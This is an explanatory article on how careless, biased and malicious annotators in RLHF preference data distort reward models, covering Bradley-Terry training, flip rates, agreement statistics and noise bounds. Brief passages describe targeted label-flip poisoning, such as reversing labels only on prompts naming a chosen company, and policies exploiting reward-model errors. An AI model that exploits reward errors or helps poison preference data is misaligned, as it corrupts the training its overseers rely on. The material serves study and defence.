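# How many biased or careless annotators a preference dataset can absorb before a reward model learns their errors

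## What are annotators' errors, and what would it mean for a reward model to learn them?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. To build one, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person picks, and adjust the model until it tends to score the picked responses higher. They then use the scores to train or steer a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

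Developers turned to RLHF because for many tasks nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asks readers which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question with no answer key. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT. Today it is one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics.

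Annotators are the people, and increasingly the language models, that make the choices. A preference label records one choice. Some annotators guess, some share a bias, and a few may lie. How many of them a dataset can absorb before the reward model reproduces their errors depends on the kind of error and on what counts as reproducing it.

### From one choice to the policy

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A is one line long and says ten to twelve minutes. Response B praises the question, runs to three paragraphs and recommends four minutes, which leaves the yolk runny. An annotator picks A. If several annotators judged the pair, the developers may first combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Response A then enters the dataset as "chosen" and B as "rejected". Both responses in a pair can be wrong because, as Lambert points out, "chosen"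 means only better than the alternative.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training consists of making the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all pairs:

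loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The reward margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is 1.5. The model therefore assigns a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, to an annotator preferring A, and the loss is about 0.20. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability and loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

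If the annotator picks B by mistake, the scores stay the same, but the margin becomes −1.5, the probability of the recorded choice falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Each label pushes on the margin with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. The correct label would have pushed with a force of 0.18, while the mistaken one pushes the other way with a force of 0.82, about four and a half times as hard. A wrong label therefore pushes hardest where the model was confidently right, and correct labels on similar pairs must be numerous enough to outweigh it.

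From here there are three common routes to the policy, which is the language model that developers train or select to score well.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting version, so the algorithm maximises the expected score minus β times the drift. The drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the penalty's weight. According to Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty is used because a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

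Best-of-N sampling is simpler and does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the score for a response with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the starting version's probability for it. The policy serves as its own reward model, so a wrong label affects it directly.

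Reinforcement learning can amplify the errors a reward model has learned. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this happening when reward models memorise wrong patterns from noisy labels. Optimising a policy for high scores also favours responses that the reward model overrates.

### Careless, biased and malicious annotators

A careless annotator chooses at random, clicking on one of the two egg recipes without reading either, and gets about half of their labels wrong.

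A biased annotator makes errors that consistently favor some feature. This person reads both recipes and picks B because it is longer, or because it complimented the question. Lambert lists length, flattery and formatting among the common sources of bias, along with "prefix bias", where annotators give too much weight to a response's opening words. Bista adds confidence, because annotators may prefer a wrong answer that is fluent.

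Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of these two is more harmful. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows this by simulation, though its subject is language models that annotate data for scientific research, not reward models. It compares an annotator who is right 85% of the time and errs at random with two who are right about 94% of the time but whose errors depend on the variable under study. One of the two more accurate annotators misses 3% of the positive cases in the treated group and 30% in the untreated group, so those labels would badly distort an estimate of the treatment's effect.

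A malicious annotator mislabels on purpose. Some pick the worse response every time, while subtler ones answer honestly except when a prompt mentions a certain company. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts deliberate mislabeling with ordinary noise, which comes from slips and limited expertise. An attacker chooses which labels to flip to steer the policy toward a target, and can do this without adding many new pairs.

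When a project asks for ratings instead of choices, an annotator may look unreliable only because they use the scale differently from other people. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) simulated annotators who squeeze a scale of 0 to 10 into 2 to 8. If the squeeze is even, ratings of 9 and 4 become 7.4 and 4.4. The order stays the same, so a preference label made from the two ratings is still correct. The squeeze did more damage than random noise in that study, but the model was trained to predict the ratings themselves and was evaluated by R², the share of the variation in ratings that it explained. A reward model that learns from pairs would be largely unaffected. The squeeze still causes problems if developers round the ratings, which creates ties, or compare one person's 6 with another person's 7.

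Bias and carelessness are types of behaviour more than types of people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift one person's labels over time, so the same annotator could be careful in the morning and careless by evening.

### Shares of labels and shares of people

Researchers measure contamination in different units. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with a fixed probability. This probability is a flip rate, which measures the share of labels affected. Sprejer and colleagues used personas as annotators, which are language models prompted to judge as a described kind of person would. They replaced a share of these annotators, and that share is a contamination rate. Studies of attacks usually report a poison rate, the share of training pairs that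 the attacker supplied or relabelled.

The conversion from people to labels depends on what the people do. Take a dataset in which 20% of annotators are unreliable, everyone judges equally many pairs, and everyone else is always right:

| What the unreliable 20% do | Share of their own labels that are wrong | Flip rate of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50% | 10% |
| Always pick the longer response, which is the worse one in 40% of pairs | 40% | 8% |
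| Reverse every label | 100% | 20% |
| Reverse only the 1 pair in 100 that mentions a certain company | 1% | 0.2% |
| Use a narrower rating scale but keep the order | 0% | 0% |

So a finding that reward models tolerate a flip rate of 20% would mean they tolerate 40% of annotators being careless if those annotators guess at random, but only 20% if they reverse every label. Annotators who favor longer responses can do more harm than guessers despite a lower flip rate, because their mistakes all teach the model to favor length. Workloads are also uneven. If one annotator in a hundred supplies a tenth of the labels, a contamination rate of 1% among annotators can affect 10% of the data.

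### When no label is the right one

All of this assumes that each pair has a correct label. The boiled egg pair has one, but the goldfish poems probably don't. Bista gives a more everyday example, a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy.

Whether a minority vote is a mistake depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A label is then wrong whenever the designers would disagree with it, and they can overrule it freely. Annotators may instead supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. If the aim is to learn what a community finds offensive, a 70–30 split is itself the result, and changing the 30% to match the majority would misreport it. Or annotators may hold a kind of authority, as a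 representative sample of the public whose choices settle the matter, in which case their disagreement with an outside standard is not an error.

The Bradley-Terry model fits the same margin to honest disagreement as to annotator error. When 70% of labels favour A, the best-fitting margin is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether the other 30% come from people who really prefer B or are slips by people who would favour A on reflection.

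A label may also express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", given by people who hold no opinion, to genuine preferences. In two RLHF datasets, annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than varying at random, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

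Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by taking an existing dataset, treating its labels as the truth and reversing a known share of them. An "error" in such an experiment is a departure from the original label, which may itself have been a mistake, so a dataset with a nominal flip rate of 10% may also contain errors from the original labeling.

### Four ways to learn an error

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. By this measure, a model has learned its annotators' errors when it starts to rank pairs in the wrong order.

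Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If the margin between the two egg recipes shrinks from 1.5 to 0.1, the model's confidence in A drops from 82% to 52%, but the pair still counts as correct. Shrinking margins are therefore a separate sense in which a reward model can learn annotators' errors, and they appear well before accuracy falls much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices between chatbot responses, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were swapped for one with 2 billion. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and it fell to chance (50%) only when half of the labels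 were swapped.

The effect of a shrunken margin depends on how developers use the reward model. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so halving every score doesn't change which response it picks. In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy stays closer to where it started unless developers rescale the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if its scores for the policy's responses vary too little.

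A reward model can also learn to favour an irrelevant feature. Biased annotators can cause this, but so can random errors. In Wu's experiment nobody favoured long responses, yet the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Wu attributes this to the model relying on surface cues as the real signal weakens. Accuracy may not reveal a learned bias at all. If longer responses are better in most test pairs, a preference for length raises accuracy, and if the same biased annotators labelled the test pairs, accuracy rises as the model learns their bias.

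Lastly, the model may give wrong scores only in certain cases, such as when a prompt names a company the attacker has chosen. If one test prompt in a thousand names that company and the model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point and its average margin barely changes. The attacker needs only enough bad labels to outweigh the good ones on those prompts, however large the rest of the dataset is.

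Each of these failures therefore has its own threshold, and it is hard to tell from the reward model's output when one has been crossed. Wu also ran best-of-N with the corrupted models, choosing among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. With half of the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than responses picked at random. The corrupted model's own scores for them still rose with N, because the highest score in a larger set tends to be higher even when the scores are unrelated to quality.

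## How unreliable are the preference labels already in use?

Public preference datasets have no answer key, so researchers can't count the errors in them directly. They usually measure agreement instead, which is how often two people who judge the same pair of responses pick the same one.

### How often annotators agree

The best-known agreement rates date from 2020 to 2022. Three OpenAI papers report them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) covers summaries of Reddit posts, *WebGPT* (2021) covers answers a model researched on the web, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, covers general instructions. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports one for HH-RLHF. Among newer papers, *TaP* (2025) includes a human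 check of 300 pairs labelled by language models, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers 1,350 pairs of AI agent responses that may leak private information.

| Year | Data | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Reddit summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries | Annotators with researchers | 73% |
| 2021 | *WebGPT* | Annotators with each other | 73% |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Annotators with each other | 73% (77% in a second group that supplied no training data) |
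| 2022 | HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
| 2025 | *TaP* | Annotators with each other | Nearly 80% |
| 2026 | *PrivacyAlign* | Annotators with each other | 78% |

Two people choosing between two responses at random would agree half the time, so most of these figures are about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The newer figures are slightly higher, but the tasks differ too much for this to show that annotators have improved.

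On the part of the summarization data that the researchers had labelled most, they agreed with each other 73% of the time, slightly less often than their hired annotators agreed with them (77%). Shen and colleagues quote a similar figure of 76% for summarization, but OpenAI's estimate for the whole training set was 73%. Agreement also varied with the pair of summaries and the annotator. It was about 65% when the least proficient annotators compared two outputs of the same model, and about 85% when the most proficient compared a model's summary with a human one.

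The 63% for HH-RLHF is the outlier, and it comes from only about 320 comparisons. Anthropic's researchers suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But they had already excluded every pair for which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement. The pairs may simply be hard to judge, since Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model.

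Some teams report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* also judged whether each response omitted something. They flagged 16.5% of responses and agreed 75.8% of the time, but two people who flagged 16.5% of responses at random would agree 72.4% of the time. κ is therefore only 0.12 for omissions, compared with 0.61 for the preference labels.

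*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of 40,476 comparisons, has a much higher κ of 0.890, on a version of the measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports only 0.389 on the same kind of κ for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, but it includes pairs that the public version leaves out because annotators disagreed too much. The gap may partly reflect which pairs each team counted, so it doesn't show that the newer annotators were more reliable.

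### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each annotator independently gets a share ε of them wrong. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

At 73% agreement, the error rate ε is about 16%. In HH-RLHF, researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which puts the crowdworkers' error rate at about 25% if both groups were equally fallible, and 37% if the researchers were always right.

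But the same 73% could arise in other ways. If half of the pairs are toss-ups and annotators agree on 96% of the rest, overall agreement is again 73%, while the error rate on pairs that have an answer is only 2%. Shared mistakes, by contrast, make labels look more reliable than they are. If every annotator picks the longer response, agreement is perfect however many of those choices are wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who weren't expected to do much fact-checking, often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, and two annotators who both make that mistake count as agreeing. Language models used as annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but models with a shared bias would do that too.

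In the summarization data, where several annotators had labelled the same pair, replacing a single label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The expected rise would be about six points if annotators made independent mistakes at the rate calculated above, and about one point in the toss-up scenario. Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from toss-ups, but it was not necessarily error, because a majority vote also reflects tastes that most annotators share. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%, which suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, though some researchers may have deferred to a colleague.

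Averages over many labels are even steadier. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human preference labels into random halves and estimated from each half which ad placements people preferred. The reliability was 0.966 for unlabelled ads and 0.975 for labelled ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Any bias the annotators share would appear in both halves, so this is evidence of stability, not accuracy.

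Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. They used MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five each. They called a preference "diverging" if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

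| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
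| Both responses refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or made-up content in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes don't involve a mistake. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response took 356 words to set out factors to consider and the other took 53, and people reasonably differ over which they prefer. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's virtues in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next, both of which are fair readings of the request.

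The last row comes closest to annotator error. It covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. Multiplying each percentage in that row by the share of diverging pairs gives 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset, far below the 16% given by the simple formula.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error. But their taxonomy has no category for careless clicks, so a random choice between a long answer and a short one looks like a disagreement about length. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 examples from each dataset by cause, they agreed only moderately, with κ just under 0.6. The frequencies show how much disagreement could plausibly be explained without annotator error, which may be more than taste actually caused.

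Unclear instructions can also make good annotators look unreliable. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, began with criteria for harmful answers that proved too simple. Agreement in its quality checks rose by about 15% after a change of approach.

### When the same person answers twice

Asking one person the same question twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so nobody else was better placed to judge. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A move to "about the same" would also count as a change,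 so the other 32% may not all be reversals.

Ten people is a small sample, and the task was unusual. Still, if people contradict themselves this often, inconsistency can explain much of the disagreement between different people, even if their tastes are the same. That weakens the case for treating nearly all disagreement as legitimate.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently annotators scored similar items in two existing datasets that collect scores instead of choices. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar items scored by the same annotator. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, a threshold they chose because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. By this criterion,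 annotators were inconsistent on 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (36%).

In PRISM, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, compared with 20% when all annotators' similar pairs are pooled. Both figures can be true only if a minority of annotators with many similar pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave both 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced on one day and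 evasive on another. Only four cases pointed to confusion about the task or poor reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, so inattention alone may not explain the three scores for a greeting. The distinction matters little for a reward model, since a label from someone with no preference carries no more information than one from someone who wasn't reading.

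The PluriHarms figure needs more caution. Its 673 observations come from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, by the paper's own analysis, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a gap between the scores may be correct. The paper also gives a stricter count, which includes only cases where equivalent prompts were scored more than 30 points apart or where the less harmful prompt was rated more harmful by over 15 points. On that count, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) were inconsistent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

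None of these percentages is a flip rate, because scores can shift without changing which response ranks higher. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so leaving out inconsistent annotators can change a majority verdict.

### Annotators who defend the wrong choice

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were switched. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, participants saw one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify the choice. In four of these ten times, Wu showed them the response they had rejected. Participants wrote a justification without pointing out the switch in 91% of the 200 swaps,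 and 39 of the 50 didn't point out any of their four.

One pair of responses explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that linked the name to Venus. Wu then displayed the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and "the sun". The participant praised its specific and accurate information.

The swap came after the participant's original label was recorded and did not change it, so the 91% is not an error rate. The result also doesn't show that people chose at random. Someone can pick the better answer for a good reason and then forget which one it was, especially when the page no longer shows the two side by side. Nine participants who had not challenged a single swap described the manipulation in the closing questionnaire, so some people noticed without objecting.

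The experiment is more informative about whether written explanations can catch mistakes. Wu's participants defended choices they had never made, and these justifications matched the genuine ones in length and timing. If an annotator clicks the wrong response by accident and the developers ask for a written reason as a check, the annotator may well defend the mistake, and the developers would have no obvious way to tell.

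Wu's participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, closer to chance than to Anthropic's 63%. If both groups were equally fallible and every pair had a correct answer, each would be wrong on about a third of the pairs. Different criteria may explain part of the disagreement. For the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, while Wu's participants picked the better one. A participant who prefers a frank answer to a cautious refusal could contradict such a label without misreading anything.

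### Labels that software flags as suspect

Software can estimate label errors without anyone judging the pairs again. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* ran an open-source tool called Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab flags an example when a classifier trained on other examples from the dataset confidently predicts a different label. It flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset, but only 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 3.58% of HelpSteer and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

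A flag means that a classifier and an annotator disagreed, and either may be wrong. If the labels were evenly split, a classifier that had learned nothing useful would disagree with about half of them. Flag rates of 39% and 48% may therefore mainly mean that the preferences are hard to predict.

Another reason for doubt is that the classifier seems to have judged each HH-RLHF response on its own. The researchers counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in Wu's experiments. If an annotator chose a bad response over a worse one, a classifier given only the bad response will predict "rejected" and flag the correct label as an error.

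A low percentage of flagged labels doesn't guarantee quality either, because the classifier easily learns errors that follow a consistent pattern and then predicts them instead of flagging them. Wu recalls that UltraFeedback once had a scoring bug, and that fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

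### How many people supplied the labels

A small number of people labelled each of the early datasets, and some did far more than others. Roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data for HH-RLHF when Anthropic was deciding which ones to keep. Anthropic chose among them by the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter them by label accuracy. For *WebGPT*, OpenAI used 56 contractors, and the top five provided about half of the data, which included example answers as well as comparisons. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT and 70 on BeaverTails.

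The table below shows how one unreliable annotator could affect each dataset if all the others were always right. The entries for InstructGPT and BeaverTails are based on the assumption that annotators shared the work equally.

| Dataset | Share of the data from one person | Flip rate if that person guesses | Flip rate if that person reverses every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (average of the top 20) | 4% | 2% | 4% |
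| *WebGPT* (average of the top 5) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| InstructGPT | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| *BeaverTails* | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Five careless people among Anthropic's 20 most prolific annotators would be enough to bring the flip rate to 10%. By the same arithmetic, a few prolific annotators could introduce a shared bias into a dataset even if most annotators did not have it.

For InstructGPT, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add 36 related labels to the data. In its summarization project, OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

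Quality checks give a rough idea of how common careless work is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 original judgments, or 15.5%, because the response pair was incomplete or the participant had failed an attention check or behaved abnormally. Some of those judgments were probably honest, and some careless ones probably got through, since a person can pass an attention check and still guess on the real pairs. BeaverTails had inspectors re-examine batches of labels and accepted a batch if agreement was at least 90%, so a batch could pass with one contested label in ten. It considered 100% agreement neither feasible nor commercially viable for the company supplying the annotators.

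## Why do random mistakes partly cancel out, and what do they cost?

Suppose 100 attentive annotators read the two egg recipes from earlier, and 80 of them pick A, the recipe that works. A software fault then reverses each label with 30% probability. On average, 24 of A's votes move to B and 6 of B's votes move to A, which leaves A ahead by 62 to 38. The lead shrinks because random errors move more votes away from the leading side than from the trailing side. As long as the flip rate stays below 50%, the leading side keeps its majority on average.

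In general, if a share p of honest labels favours A and the flip rate is ε, the share that favours A in the dataset is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies response A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. The lead disappears when half the labels are flipped, and beyond that most labels favor the wrong response.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that DPO with unlimited data learns this diluted share, q, instead of p. A reward model that fits each pair exactly also learns q. Its margin is log(q/(1 − q)), so for the egg recipes it falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The ranking is still right, but the margin is almost two thirds smaller.

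Shen and colleagues saw this in trained reward models. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities clustered closer to 0.5, soonest on HH-RLHF and LMSYS (a set of votes on chatbot answers). Some of the lost confidence had been unjustified. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086.

### Where the 50% limit breaks down

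Random flips shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. At a flip rate of 30%, the margin drops from 4.60 to 0.83 for a pair on which 99% of honest annotators agree, and from 0.41 to 0.16 for a pair on which 60% agree. No margin can exceed log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, at this flip rate, because even a unanimous preference turns into a 70–30 split.

This uneven shrinkage can reverse a ranking at flip rates well below 50%. Suppose four responses to one prompt, W, X, Y and Z, have true scores of 4.5, 4, 2 and 0. Annotators compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z, but never W with X. The true margins are 4.5, 2 and 2. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned margins shrink to 1.35, 0.99 and 0.99. The reward model then places W 1.35 points above Z but X 1.97 points above Z, so it ranks X over W. Enough direct comparisons of W and X would correct this, but more labels on the same three pairs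 would not.

This happens because the flipped labels no longer follow any Bradley-Terry model, in which margins along a chain have to add up. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training on such data finds the closest Bradley-Terry fit, with more weight on the pairs that people compare more often. Real reward models link responses through many shared features instead of a single chain, so reversals are probably rarer than this example might suggest.

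### From flipped labels back to people

Careless annotators in effect reverse half of their labels, and inverters reverse all of them. If a share c of annotators are careless, a share m are inverters, and everyone does the same amount of work, then

ε = c/2 + m, or equivalently 1 − 2ε = 1 − c − 2m

A random guess wastes one label, but an inverted label also cancels out someone else's. Guessers flip only half their labels on average, so a flip rate of 30% could come from 60% of annotators guessing or 30% inverting every label. The table converts other flip rates the same way and shows the effect on a pair where 80% of honest annotators would prefer A.

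| Flip rate | Careless annotators needed to produce it | Inverters needed to produce it | Share of labels for A | Margin | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 80% | 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 |
| 45% | 90% | 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100 |
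| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Carelessness alone can't erase a majority unless everybody guesses. Inverters can do it once they make up half of the annotators.

### The price in labels

To find out which recipe people prefer, a developer has to distinguish A's lead from chance. With n labels, the share of votes for A typically misses its long-run value by about 1/(2√n). Flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε, so this error has to shrink in the same proportion, which takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This gives the last column of the table.

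For the egg recipes, five honest labels produce a majority for A 94% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, it takes about 41 labels to do as well. That is about eight times as many, a little more than the table's 6.25, because honest labels vary less when most annotators prefer the same response. The table's figure is about right for closely matched responses.

Hardly anyone buys 41 labels for one pair. A reward model is trained on many pairs that share a pattern, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one, so the extra labels can come from new prompts.

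Developers need some of the extra labels only because they don't know who is guessing. If 60% of annotators guess, the other 40% supply all the information. A developer who could drop the guessers' labels would have to collect 2.5 times as many labels to end up with the same number of honest ones. Leaving the guesses in means collecting 6.25 times as many, because the guesses add noise.

Theorists have proved the same penalty for whole models. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show that the error in a policy's learned parameters is at most of the order of

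1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this bound level as ε rises again takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Their proof is for a version of DPO with a training loss that corrects for a known flip rate, and they extend the method to reward models. The correction removes the bias that flips introduce into the margins, but developers still have to pay for the extra labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, derive the same factor for reward models and DPO together.

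No method is likely to avoid this added error, for a reason that comes from privacy research. In randomised response, an old survey technique, a chance device reverses some answers at a known rate so that no single answer exposes the person who gave it. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) applies the technique to preference labels. Reversing labels for privacy is mathematically the same as random error, as *SquareχPO* (2025) points out, so limits on one also apply to the other. Zhou and colleagues note that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) matches a proven lower bound on the worst-case error of any method.

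These bounds describe how fast the effect of random mistakes grows, but they are of little use for deciding how many labels to buy. They contain unspecified constants, the sharpest ones assume that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and Zhou and colleagues' bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and two related methods under uncorrected training that stops after a limited number of steps, which is closer to normal practice. If the examples form two well-separated clusters, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new pairs until the flip rate ε comes close to 50%, and the remaining gap to 50% narrows roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For less tidy data, the number of labels has to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1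 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Halving γ quadruples this bound, as does raising the flip rate from zero to 25%.

Im and Li also compared two sets of test statements about an AI's own inclinations, one on "acausal trades" (deals between parties that can't communicate) and one on removing safety precautions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of the two sides of the question were 18.3 apart for acausal trades and 5.1 apart for safety precautions, and accuracy held up at higher flip rates for acausal trades. A smaller model separated the two sides less well on both questions and tolerated less noise, so the accuracy lost at a given flip rate depends on the model as well as on the labels.

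### Noise on top of noise

When experimenters flip labels, they add errors to a dataset that already has some. If a share a of the labels is wrong and the experimenter reverses a share b at random, some of the reversals land on wrong labels and correct them. The combined flip rate is

a + b − 2ab

so 20% and 30% make 38%. The same rule covers a mixed workforce. If attentive annotators are wrong 16% of the time, the rate that 73% agreement implied under the simplest assumptions, and 60% of annotators guess, the flip rate is 36%.

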